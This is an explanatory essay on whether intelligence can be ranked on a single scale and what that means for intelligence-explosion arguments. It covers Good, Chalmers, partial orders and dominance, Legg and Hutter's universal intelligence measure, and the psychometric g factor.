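# Whether intelligence is one dimension or many, and what follows for self-improving AI

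## The intelligence explosion argument and where it uses a single scale

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable successor. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s, and the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into a formal argument in 2010. Many writers call the event "the singularity". On most accounts it ends in superintelligence, meaning machines that are far more intelligent than any person.

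For decades, the intelligence explosion was discussed mainly in science fiction, on internet forums and by a few academics. That has changed because AI systems now do a good part of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company: in March 2026, AI systems did 1% of its research and development work on their own, with people supervising only in broad outline, and by August they did 26%. Also in August, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reported that prominent AI developers say their technology is on the verge of the singularity.

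People who describe the intelligence explosion usually treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height. They expect machines to surpass us on this scale and to become better at building the next machine the higher they rise. Neither part of this picture is obvious. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division but can do nothing beyond arithmetic, so it is hard to place on the same scale as mice, children and physicists.

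### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

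The definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that meets it surpasses people at design too. We could check this one activity at a time, without a scale of intelligence. But the phrase "even better machines" leaves open what those machines are better at. If the second machine designs better than the first and does everything else worse, it is unclear that intelligence has exploded.

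Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that Good's claim makes most sense if there is one unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to artificial agents. An earlier essay by Good, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), supports this reading because it places minds on a single scale and uses money to measure the distance between them. Good imagined engineers who first build a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard. For many times the money, they could then build one to match a baby, and for a small percentage more, a "baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

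### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted a version in which a sceptic would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

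1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, give or take a century.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly empty.

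Chalmers calls the three claims the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He argues for equivalence on the grounds that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. He argues for extension on the grounds that we are likely to reach AI by a method that engineers can keep improving, as they can improve a program or a learning algorithm. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, he observes, but nobody can easily extend that method. Only the amplification premise, which rests on an induction, involves the feedback loop that would produce an explosion.

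Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. Each later system (AI₂, AI₃ and so on) is defined as one that the previous system created and that exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. Chalmers then needs two claims. The first is that if any system in the sequence exists, it will create the next, absent defeaters. The second is that a long enough sequence reaches AI++.

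AI₀ builds AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. Chalmers supposes that a system δ more intelligent than its creator can build something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could build. Since AI₀ could build AI₁, AI₁ can build a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, which is AI₂. The same reasoning applied to AI₂ gives AI₃, and so on. The sequence need not go on forever, since a hundred steps would be enough if a gain of a hundred times δ amounts to superintelligence.

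The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If the first step adds 10 units, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, intelligence rises at every generation but the total gain never exceeds 20 units. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that δ is a fixed minimum, so a series of shrinking steps is not the sequence he described. His logic is right, but it moves the dispute to whether AI₃ or AI₄ will ever exist, which Chalmers accepts is the real question. Evidence from a few generations would not settle it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that gains over a limited number of generations need not lead to sustained acceleration.

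The argument assumes that "more intelligent by δ" means something. Chalmers acknowledges this, and makes the "simplifying assumption" that there is "an intelligence measure that assigns an intelligence value ...". He also grants that someone might deny that any single property should be called intelligence, or that anyone can measure and compare the relevant properties.

### Capacities, profiles and correlations

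Two terms that don't rely on the assumption help show what it simplifies. A capacity is a specific cognitive ability, such as programming or planning, that one can compare between systems. A profile lists a system's levels on many capacities. Here are the profiles of four imaginary systems on just two capacities.

| System | Programming | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
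| D | 70 | 60 |

The systems that program well also tend to plan well. A correlation coefficient measures the strength of such a tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means they show no straight-line tendency, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

The average on both tests is 55. In programming, the four systems lie −15, −5, 5 and 15 points from that average, and in planning they lie −5, −15, 15 and 5 points from it. Multiplying each system's two distances together and adding the results gives 75 + 75 + 75 + 75 = 300. The largest total possible for scores with this much spread is 500, which is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. The correlation is 300/500, or 0.6.

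Even with this fairly strong correlation, the four systems can't be fully ranked. C and D beat A and B on both tests, but ranking A against B requires deciding how many points of planning a point of programming is worth. The coefficient also describes only these four systems, and it would drop if we added a fifth that programs brilliantly but cannot plan. Chalmers likewise points out that abilities that go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems.

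### Where the scale does its work

The definition of AI+ already requires comparing a machine with a human. This is easy if the machine is better at everything, as in Good's definition, but today's systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, while AI systems have beaten human experts on a research problem in AI safety. They think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or cyber operations long before it does so generally. During such a period, whether AI+ had arrived would depend on how much weight one gave to each capacity, a choice that a single scale obscures.

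Treating intelligence as a single scale also makes it easier to move from "more intelligent" to "better at designing machines". Good includes design ability in his definition of the first machine, which makes that machine very demanding to build. Chalmers's AI+ need only be more intelligent overall, so he relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that the thesis might fail because more intelligent systems "need not be better designers". The thesis sounds almost automatic on a single scale, since design takes intelligence, but if intelligence is a profile of separate abilities, we need evidence that design ability rises with the others.

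A teacter in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we teach someone to be a "superteacher", who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers comments that a teacher who is 10% better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He thinks AI design may well differ from teaching in this respect, but that difference doesn't follow from the form of Good's argument.

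The argument also adds many small increases in intelligence into a very large one. This requires a scale that measures the distance between minds as well as their order, because AI++ is defined as being as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers suggests that one might treat δ as a ratio and set AI++ at some multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than its creator, 49 generations would then be enough. But it is hard to say what it would mean for one mind to be 10% more intelligent than another.

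The improvements must also be in the same direction. Suppose that system A in the table builds system B, which is a better programmer, and that B then builds a copy of A, which is a better planner than B. Each new system is better than its creator in some respect, but the second is identical to A. This cannot happen on a single scale, where two improvements in a row always leave the last system above the first.

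### Faster machines and more intelligent machines

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, the designers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and so on. If physics allowed it, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The designers need not become more intelligent for this to happen. They could think the same thoughts faster, and Chalmers does not count extra speed by itself as extra intelligence.

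Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives two cases in which more speed does not bring more intelligence. If someone speeds up an entire virtual world, including its inhabitants, the inhabitants notice nothing and deal with each other as before. And in a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, a player who has found the optimal strategy cannot improve on it, however fast the hardware. But Hutter also points out that an agent with more time to think between observations should usually decide better. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, and allows that it would come close to superintelligence through speed and numbers alone.

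The distinction matters for reading current work, where the meaning of "intelligence explosion" has shifted. Chan and colleagues use the term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, with years of advances compressed into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it in terms of each generation of AI developing the next "faster and better than the last time". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) observes that some recent mathematical models start with AI that does research as well as a human and let only its computational efficiency grow, so that the same computers can do more research. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Because these models hold the AI's intelligence fixed, they avoid the problem of measuring it, but they also don't model an actual intelligence explosion.

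A labour explosion could be momentous. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. But Good and Chalmers were arguing that there would be minds roughly as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of mice, and more workers of the same quality would not obviously amount to that. Their conclusion depends on whether humans, animals and machines of every design can be placed on one scale. If they can't, it depends on whether the argument still works with particular capacities in place of intelligence, as Chalmers himself came to propose.

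## What it takes to rank minds on one scale

If intelligence can be measured on a single scale, then for any two minds, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent. A little mathematics shows how strong this condition is.

### Partial orders, total orders and weights

A partial order is a rule for comparing things that meets three conditions. Everything ranks at least as high as itself. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. And two different things never each rank at least as high as the other. "Is the same person as, or an ancestor of" is a partial order on a family. It ranks a grandmother above her grandchildren but doesn't rank two sisters against each other, since neither is the other's ancestor. A total order is a partial order that ranks every pair, as ordering by size does for whole numbers.

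One profile dominates another if it scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on at least one. If we also count each profile as level with itself, dominance is a partial order, and it leaves some pairs of profiles unranked. Here are three imaginary systems, scored from 0 to 10 on three capacities.

| System | Programming | Planning | Persuasion | Index with equal weights | Index with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
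|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.50 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8.00 | 8.50 |

C dominates both A and B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A programs better while B plans and persuades better.

A weighted index makes every pair of systems comparable. It multiplies each score by a positive weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1. Each system then has a single number, so any two either differ in rank or tie. But the ranking of A and B depends on the weights. Equal weights put B ahead, and giving programming half the weight puts A ahead. If planning and persuasion share the remaining weight, A overtakes B when the weight on programming passes 5/13, or about 38%, even though neither system has changed. C beats both under any positive weights because it has the highest score in every column.

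Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe this problem for a person choosing between actions without knowing the true state of the world. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. Decision theorists nearly all agree that one should discard dominated actions, but there is no single best way to choose among the rest. One could weight the states by how probable they seem, which amounts to a weighted index, choose the action with the best worst case ("maximin"), or choose the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest ("minimax regret").

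If we treat the three capacities like three states of the world, maximin and minimax regret disagree about A and B. A's worst score is 3 and B's is 5, so maximin favours B. But A trails B by at most 3 points, in persuasion, while B trails A by as much as 4, in programming, so minimax regret favours A. Ranking minds therefore requires choosing a method as well as the weights.

### How often one profile dominates another

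Suppose we draw two profiles at random, with n independent capacities and no ties. The first profile has a 1/2 chance of being higher on any given capacity, so it is higher on all of them with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The same is true of the second, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 1/2 for two capacities and 1/4 for three. For ten it is 1/512, about 0.2%, so hardly any pair can be ranked without weights.

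Correlation between capacities makes it much more likely that one system outscores another on all of them. Suppose two systems are compared on ten capacities, and each score is the sum of a general part, which a system brings to every capacity, and a specific part, drawn separately for each capacity from the same distribution as the general part. Any two capacities then have a correlation of 0.5. The first system wins on all ten only if its lead in the general part is larger than its deficit in every specific part. The lead and the ten deficits are eleven random quantities with the same distribution, so the lead has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest. The second system has the same chance of winning on all ten, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/11, or about 18%. For n capacities, it is 2/(n + 1). With a correlation of 1, every pair of systems can be ranked.

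Ranking minds on one scale requires either a correct set of weights for their abilities or abilities that correlate so strongly that the weights hardly matter. Critics of the single-scale view doubt that either condition holds.

### Bostrom and his critics

Much of the criticism concerns *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes differential equations for the growth of intelligence. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2020), Vincent Müller wrote that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that all intelligent agents can be ranked in a single order, though neither discusses intelligence at length in his books.

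The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a more specific complaint in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. He expects Bostrom to call the single dimension a simplifying assumption, but thinks important parts of the argument are much weaker without it, especially the expectation that AI will move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom points out that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between man and mouse, and concludes that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. Davis accepts the comparison but says the conclusion doesn't follow, because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, so the smaller gap could still take a long time to cross.

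The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which quotes Bostrom rejecting a number like IQ. Bostrom wrote that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we "would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." It might be a set of special-purpose programs that solve test questions and do little else. He also said his equations were only illustrations, and that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space. MIRI concludes that the single dimension is not essential, because an intelligence explosion could proceed through gains in one ability, such as programming, as long as the others improved along with it.

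MIRI also defends talking loosely about "intelligence" in the meantime. It imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. That phrase doesn't refer to any single quantity, and the merchant could not have made precise predictions, but he would have had a better idea of the future than someone who expected everything to stay the same.

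This is a good answer to the charge that the whole argument rests on a total order, but a weaker answer to Davis, whose complaint was about speed. MIRI's own list of important questions includes how fast the improvements would come and whether other abilities would lag far behind the one that improves explosively. Such a lag is possible only if intelligence has several dimensions, and in that case someone has to show that the other abilities would keep up.

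In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compares the single scale to the old ladder of evolution, which put humans on the top rung, although every living species comes from an equally long line of successful ancestors. He argues that if intelligence were a ladder, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla on it, and nobody has the evidence to do that. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than us at some things. He thinks no single machine will do everything better, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialised ones.

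But a general machine could lose to a specialised machine in every field and still beat every human in all of them. Kelly's trade-off rules out a machine that is best at everything, but superhuman AI doesn't require one. The trade-off also looks less severe than it did in 2017. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent feats of advanced AI models. Few people are good at both mathematical proof and computer security, but systems from one company, OpenAI, constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

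Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concede Kelly's premise. A page on their website titled *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* answers "No." They point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far surpass chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and us. The comparison doesn't establish whether it will, but it does show that we can recognise a very large gap without a scale. A specialised ability may not help the weaker side of such a gap, just as a squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't help it when people decide to cut down the wood.

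### Strange intelligence and arbitrary weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most thorough case against the linear model, their name for the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They note that talk of exponential growth in intelligence relies on this model, because plotting intelligence as a curve over time requires measuring it on a single scale.

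To build such a scale, they argue, we would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, score a system on every type, and combine the scores, perhaps with a formula that marks a system down heavily for gross incompetence at something important. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

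Choosing which tasks to include is as hard as choosing their weights. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to make computers do it. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition, but it is not clear why vision should count towards the same quantity as solving verbal puzzles. A list of tasks that people find important would also favour people. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that faulting a chess program for its failures outside chess may be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for our poor skills in the ocean.

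Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above ours with failures that few people would make, sometimes within one field. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that no person notices. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Some critics took the mislabeling as proof that such systems understand nothing, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. On this view, we can infer little about a system's other abilities from a bizarre mistake or from a high score on an IQ test, where language models already beat the human average.

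The argument about weights is convincing for systems like A and B but not for C, because no Model Y that gives credit for each ability will put C below A. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept comparisons of this kind in practice. They grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so the choice of metric hardly matters there. They also say that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. If the correlations were strong, it would lose less.

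They also predict that AI will probably not outperform us at virtually everything, since we are likely to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. That doesn't follow from the weights being arbitrary. A different design is a reason to expect an uneven profile, but C's profile is uneven too, and C would still be better at all three capacities than a person who scored 6 on each. Only evidence about particular machines can show whether they will stay below us where they are weakest.

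*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a "pluralist" view that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far they have walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where an animal does better to remember landmarks. A pluralist denies that ants and people have different degrees of a single ability called "navigation". If pluralists are right, even a profile is suspect, since its columns may not measure the same thing in every system.

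Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every way of thinking that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that it then becomes more useful to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is. A less drastic response is to compare systems by their results on a specified task. For example, we can ask whether an ant or a person gets home more reliably across a given stretch of desert, even if they do it in different ways.

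### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to find weights that don't depend on human interests takes results as its starting point. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and with rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their measure of the intelligence of an agent π is

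Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula is thus a weighted index with infinitely many capacities, one for each environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

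Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can also fit those four numbers and give 58 as the fifth, but choosing it would seem odd. A measure that gives simple environments more weight rewards agents for preferring the simpler rule, as we do here.

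The results are sensible for simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward and repeats them scores higher because it does passably in a great many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, given everything it has observed and the same weights. Legg and Hutter present the measure as a way to compare agents directly "on a single scale".

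The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. In one possible environment, the action AIXI would choose first leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine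 that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

They built these machines to cause problems, and say we should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory test for which machines are natural, so we still choose the weights when we choose a machine. The problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe with Model X and Model Y therefore affects even a measure designed to be free of human interests.

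Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet these environments barely affect an agent's score. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Another obstacle is practical, since no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness worked on estimating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

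Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all environments, so we can't avoid weights by calling one agent more intelligent only when it dominates the other. If two agents' behaviour differs in a way that affects their rewards, there is a point where they choose different actions. One possible environment leads up to that point, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. Another does the reverse. Dominance can rank minds only over a limited list of environments or abilities, which someone has to choose.

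### "Smarter than humans" without a scale

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, with a few exceptions allowed. It doesn't require weighting the domains, but someone still has to decide which ones are of interest. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still write of a "continuum of machine intelligence" with AIXI's kind of perfection at its end. But they too describe superintelligence informally as outperforming large groups of people on a very broad range of tasks.

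So "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning if we first state a purpose. We list the capacities that matter for it and check whether the machine is at least as good as humans on all of them and better on some. In the table, A and B can't be ranked when all three capacities count. If the purpose is to negotiate a contract, and only planning and persuasion matter, B dominates A. If the purpose is to write a program from someone else's plan, A is better. These verdicts don't conflict, and neither requires weighing programming against persuasion.

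We also have to say which humans we are comparing the machine with. A machine could beat any one person on the list as a whole and still lose to a team that has a specialist for each item. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass any person, however clever, while Genewein and colleagues use large organisations as the standard.

People can still disagree about the list, but those disagreements are easier to settle than ones about weights. If someone claims that a job takes no planning, we can give it to people or machines that plan badly and see how they do. We have no similar test for whether planning is 25% or 33% of intelligence.

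This way of speaking gives up some of what a scale would provide. We can say that a machine is ahead of us for some purpose, but not how far ahead, so there is no direct equivalent of Chalmers's AI++, whose definition depends on such a distance. Being ahead for one purpose also doesn't imply being ahead for others. A machine could dominate us on everything that AI research requires and still be worse than us at running a company or winning an election. Without a scale, an argument for an intelligence explosion has to show that machines which get better at building AI also get better at the other things we care about.

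How often we can rank two minds depends on how many abilities are on the list and how strongly they correlate. For two random profiles on three independent abilities, the chance that one dominates the other is 25%. If each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the chance is 50%.

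## What the g factor measures in people

People's mental abilities correlate with one another. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than not to be above average at arithmetic, and at picturing how an object would look from another side. This is the best evidence that human intelligence behaves roughly like a single quantity. Its implications for other minds, or for one mind as it improves, depend on what causes the correlations, which psychologists have debated for more than a century.

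### Spearman's school marks

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the pupils of a preparatory school in four subjects, in musical talent and in pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
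| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold, and hundreds of later studies have found it. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) says it may be the most replicated result in psychology.

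Spearman proposed that every subject draws on one common mental function, to varying degrees, and on something specific to that subject. If the common function accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their separate correlations with that function. Multiplying the classics–pitch correlation by the English–music correlation should then give the same result as multiplying classics–music by English–pitch, because both equal the product of all four subjects' correlations with the common function. In his table, the results are 0.66 × 0.51 = 0.337 and 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.340. Other sets of four subjects fit less well. For example, classics–English times French–mathematics gives 0.52, while classics–mathematics times French–English gives 0.47.

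Spearman concluded that whenever two intellectual activities are at all dissimilar, their correlation comes entirely from the common function. Larger studies refuted this. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than one common function can explain, and so do different spatial tests. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several independent "primary mental abilities" instead, but these also turned out to correlate with each other.

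### How to extract a general factor

The general factor, or g, is the one variable that best summarises a positive manifold. The simplest way to find such a variable is principal component analysis. We first rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, which makes the total variance of k tests equal to k. We then choose a weight for each test, with the squared weights adding up to 1, and compute each person's weighted total. The first principal component is the weighted total with the largest variance. That variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation table, and dividing it by k gives the component's share of the total variance.

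Suppose that all k tests correlate with each other at r. No test differs from any other, so each gets the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of a sum includes the variance of every item plus a contribution from every pair, which here gives k ones and k(k − 1) copies of r. The weights divide all of this by k:

λ₁ = [k + k(k − 1)r] / k = 1 + (k − 1)r

If every pair of ten tests correlates at 0.3, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 3.7 and accounts for 37% of the variance. It clearly stands out from the other nine components, which account for 7% each, although together they make up 63% of the variance.

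The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. At the same correlation of 0.3, the share is 65% with two tests and 31% with a hundred. For Spearman's six measures, it is about 68%. Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, which counts only the variance that tests share. In the ten-test example, it would give a factor with 30% of the total variance instead of 37%.

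*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in real test batteries. Ten equally correlated tests would produce those figures if the correlation between each pair were between about 0.33 and 0.56.

Correlations of this size make a single ranking of people useful but incomplete. If scores follow a bell curve and ten tests correlate at 0.3, one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on all ten tests only about 7% of the time. In any other pair, each person does better on some tests, so ranking them requires deciding how much weight each test gets. The choice of weights has little effect on the ranking as a whole, though two people with similar totals may change places. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) cites Samuel Wilks's 1938 theorem that if many tests all correlate positively, any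 two weighted totals with positive weights will correlate at close to 1.

### The abilities under g

In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged human abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering a string of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which is what they have already learned. The top level is g, which summarises the correlations among the broad abilities.

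Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They found that different test batteries agree about much of the rest, so it isn't just measurement error. Even among humans, some pairs of abilities correlate far more strongly than others. In one battery, the factors for numerical reasoning and perceptual fluency correlated at 0.88, while those for figural reasoning and memory correlated at only 0.26.

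### Why abilities correlate

Kovacs and Conway point out that any table of entirely positive correlations yields a general factor with which every test correlates positively. This is a theorem, so finding g adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive, and we still need to explain why they are positive.

One explanation is that people differ in a single property that affects everything they do. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and others have proposed brain size or the efficiency of neural transmission. All of these seem to matter somewhat, but none has been accepted as the cause of g. The condition of the brain's white matter, which Kovacs and Conway call a promising candidate, explains about 10% of the variance in g.

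Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in the 1910s that no such property is necessary. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test uses a sample of them. If there are 1,000 equally variable elements and each test adds up 300 chosen at random, two tests will share about 90. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, which is 90/300, or 0.3. Ten such tests would produce the 37% component described above, even though a person's strength in one element is unrelated to their strength in any other.

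Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised three objections to this theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although they should use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to have a lot in common. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, although damage to widely shared elements should weaken many abilities. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, adds that Thomson never meant the model as a literal description of the mind, and argues that it essentially restates Spearman's ideas. But *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that Thomson's and Spearman's models, though statistically indistinguishable, offer "radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

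A third possibility is that abilities help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) calls this mutualism and compares the mind to a lake. Clean water, plentiful plants and diverse fish support each other, so a biologist who found that they tend to occur together would not conclude that lakes differ in some single "lake energy".

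Their model borrows an equation from ecology. The level of ability i, written xᵢ, changes over time at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

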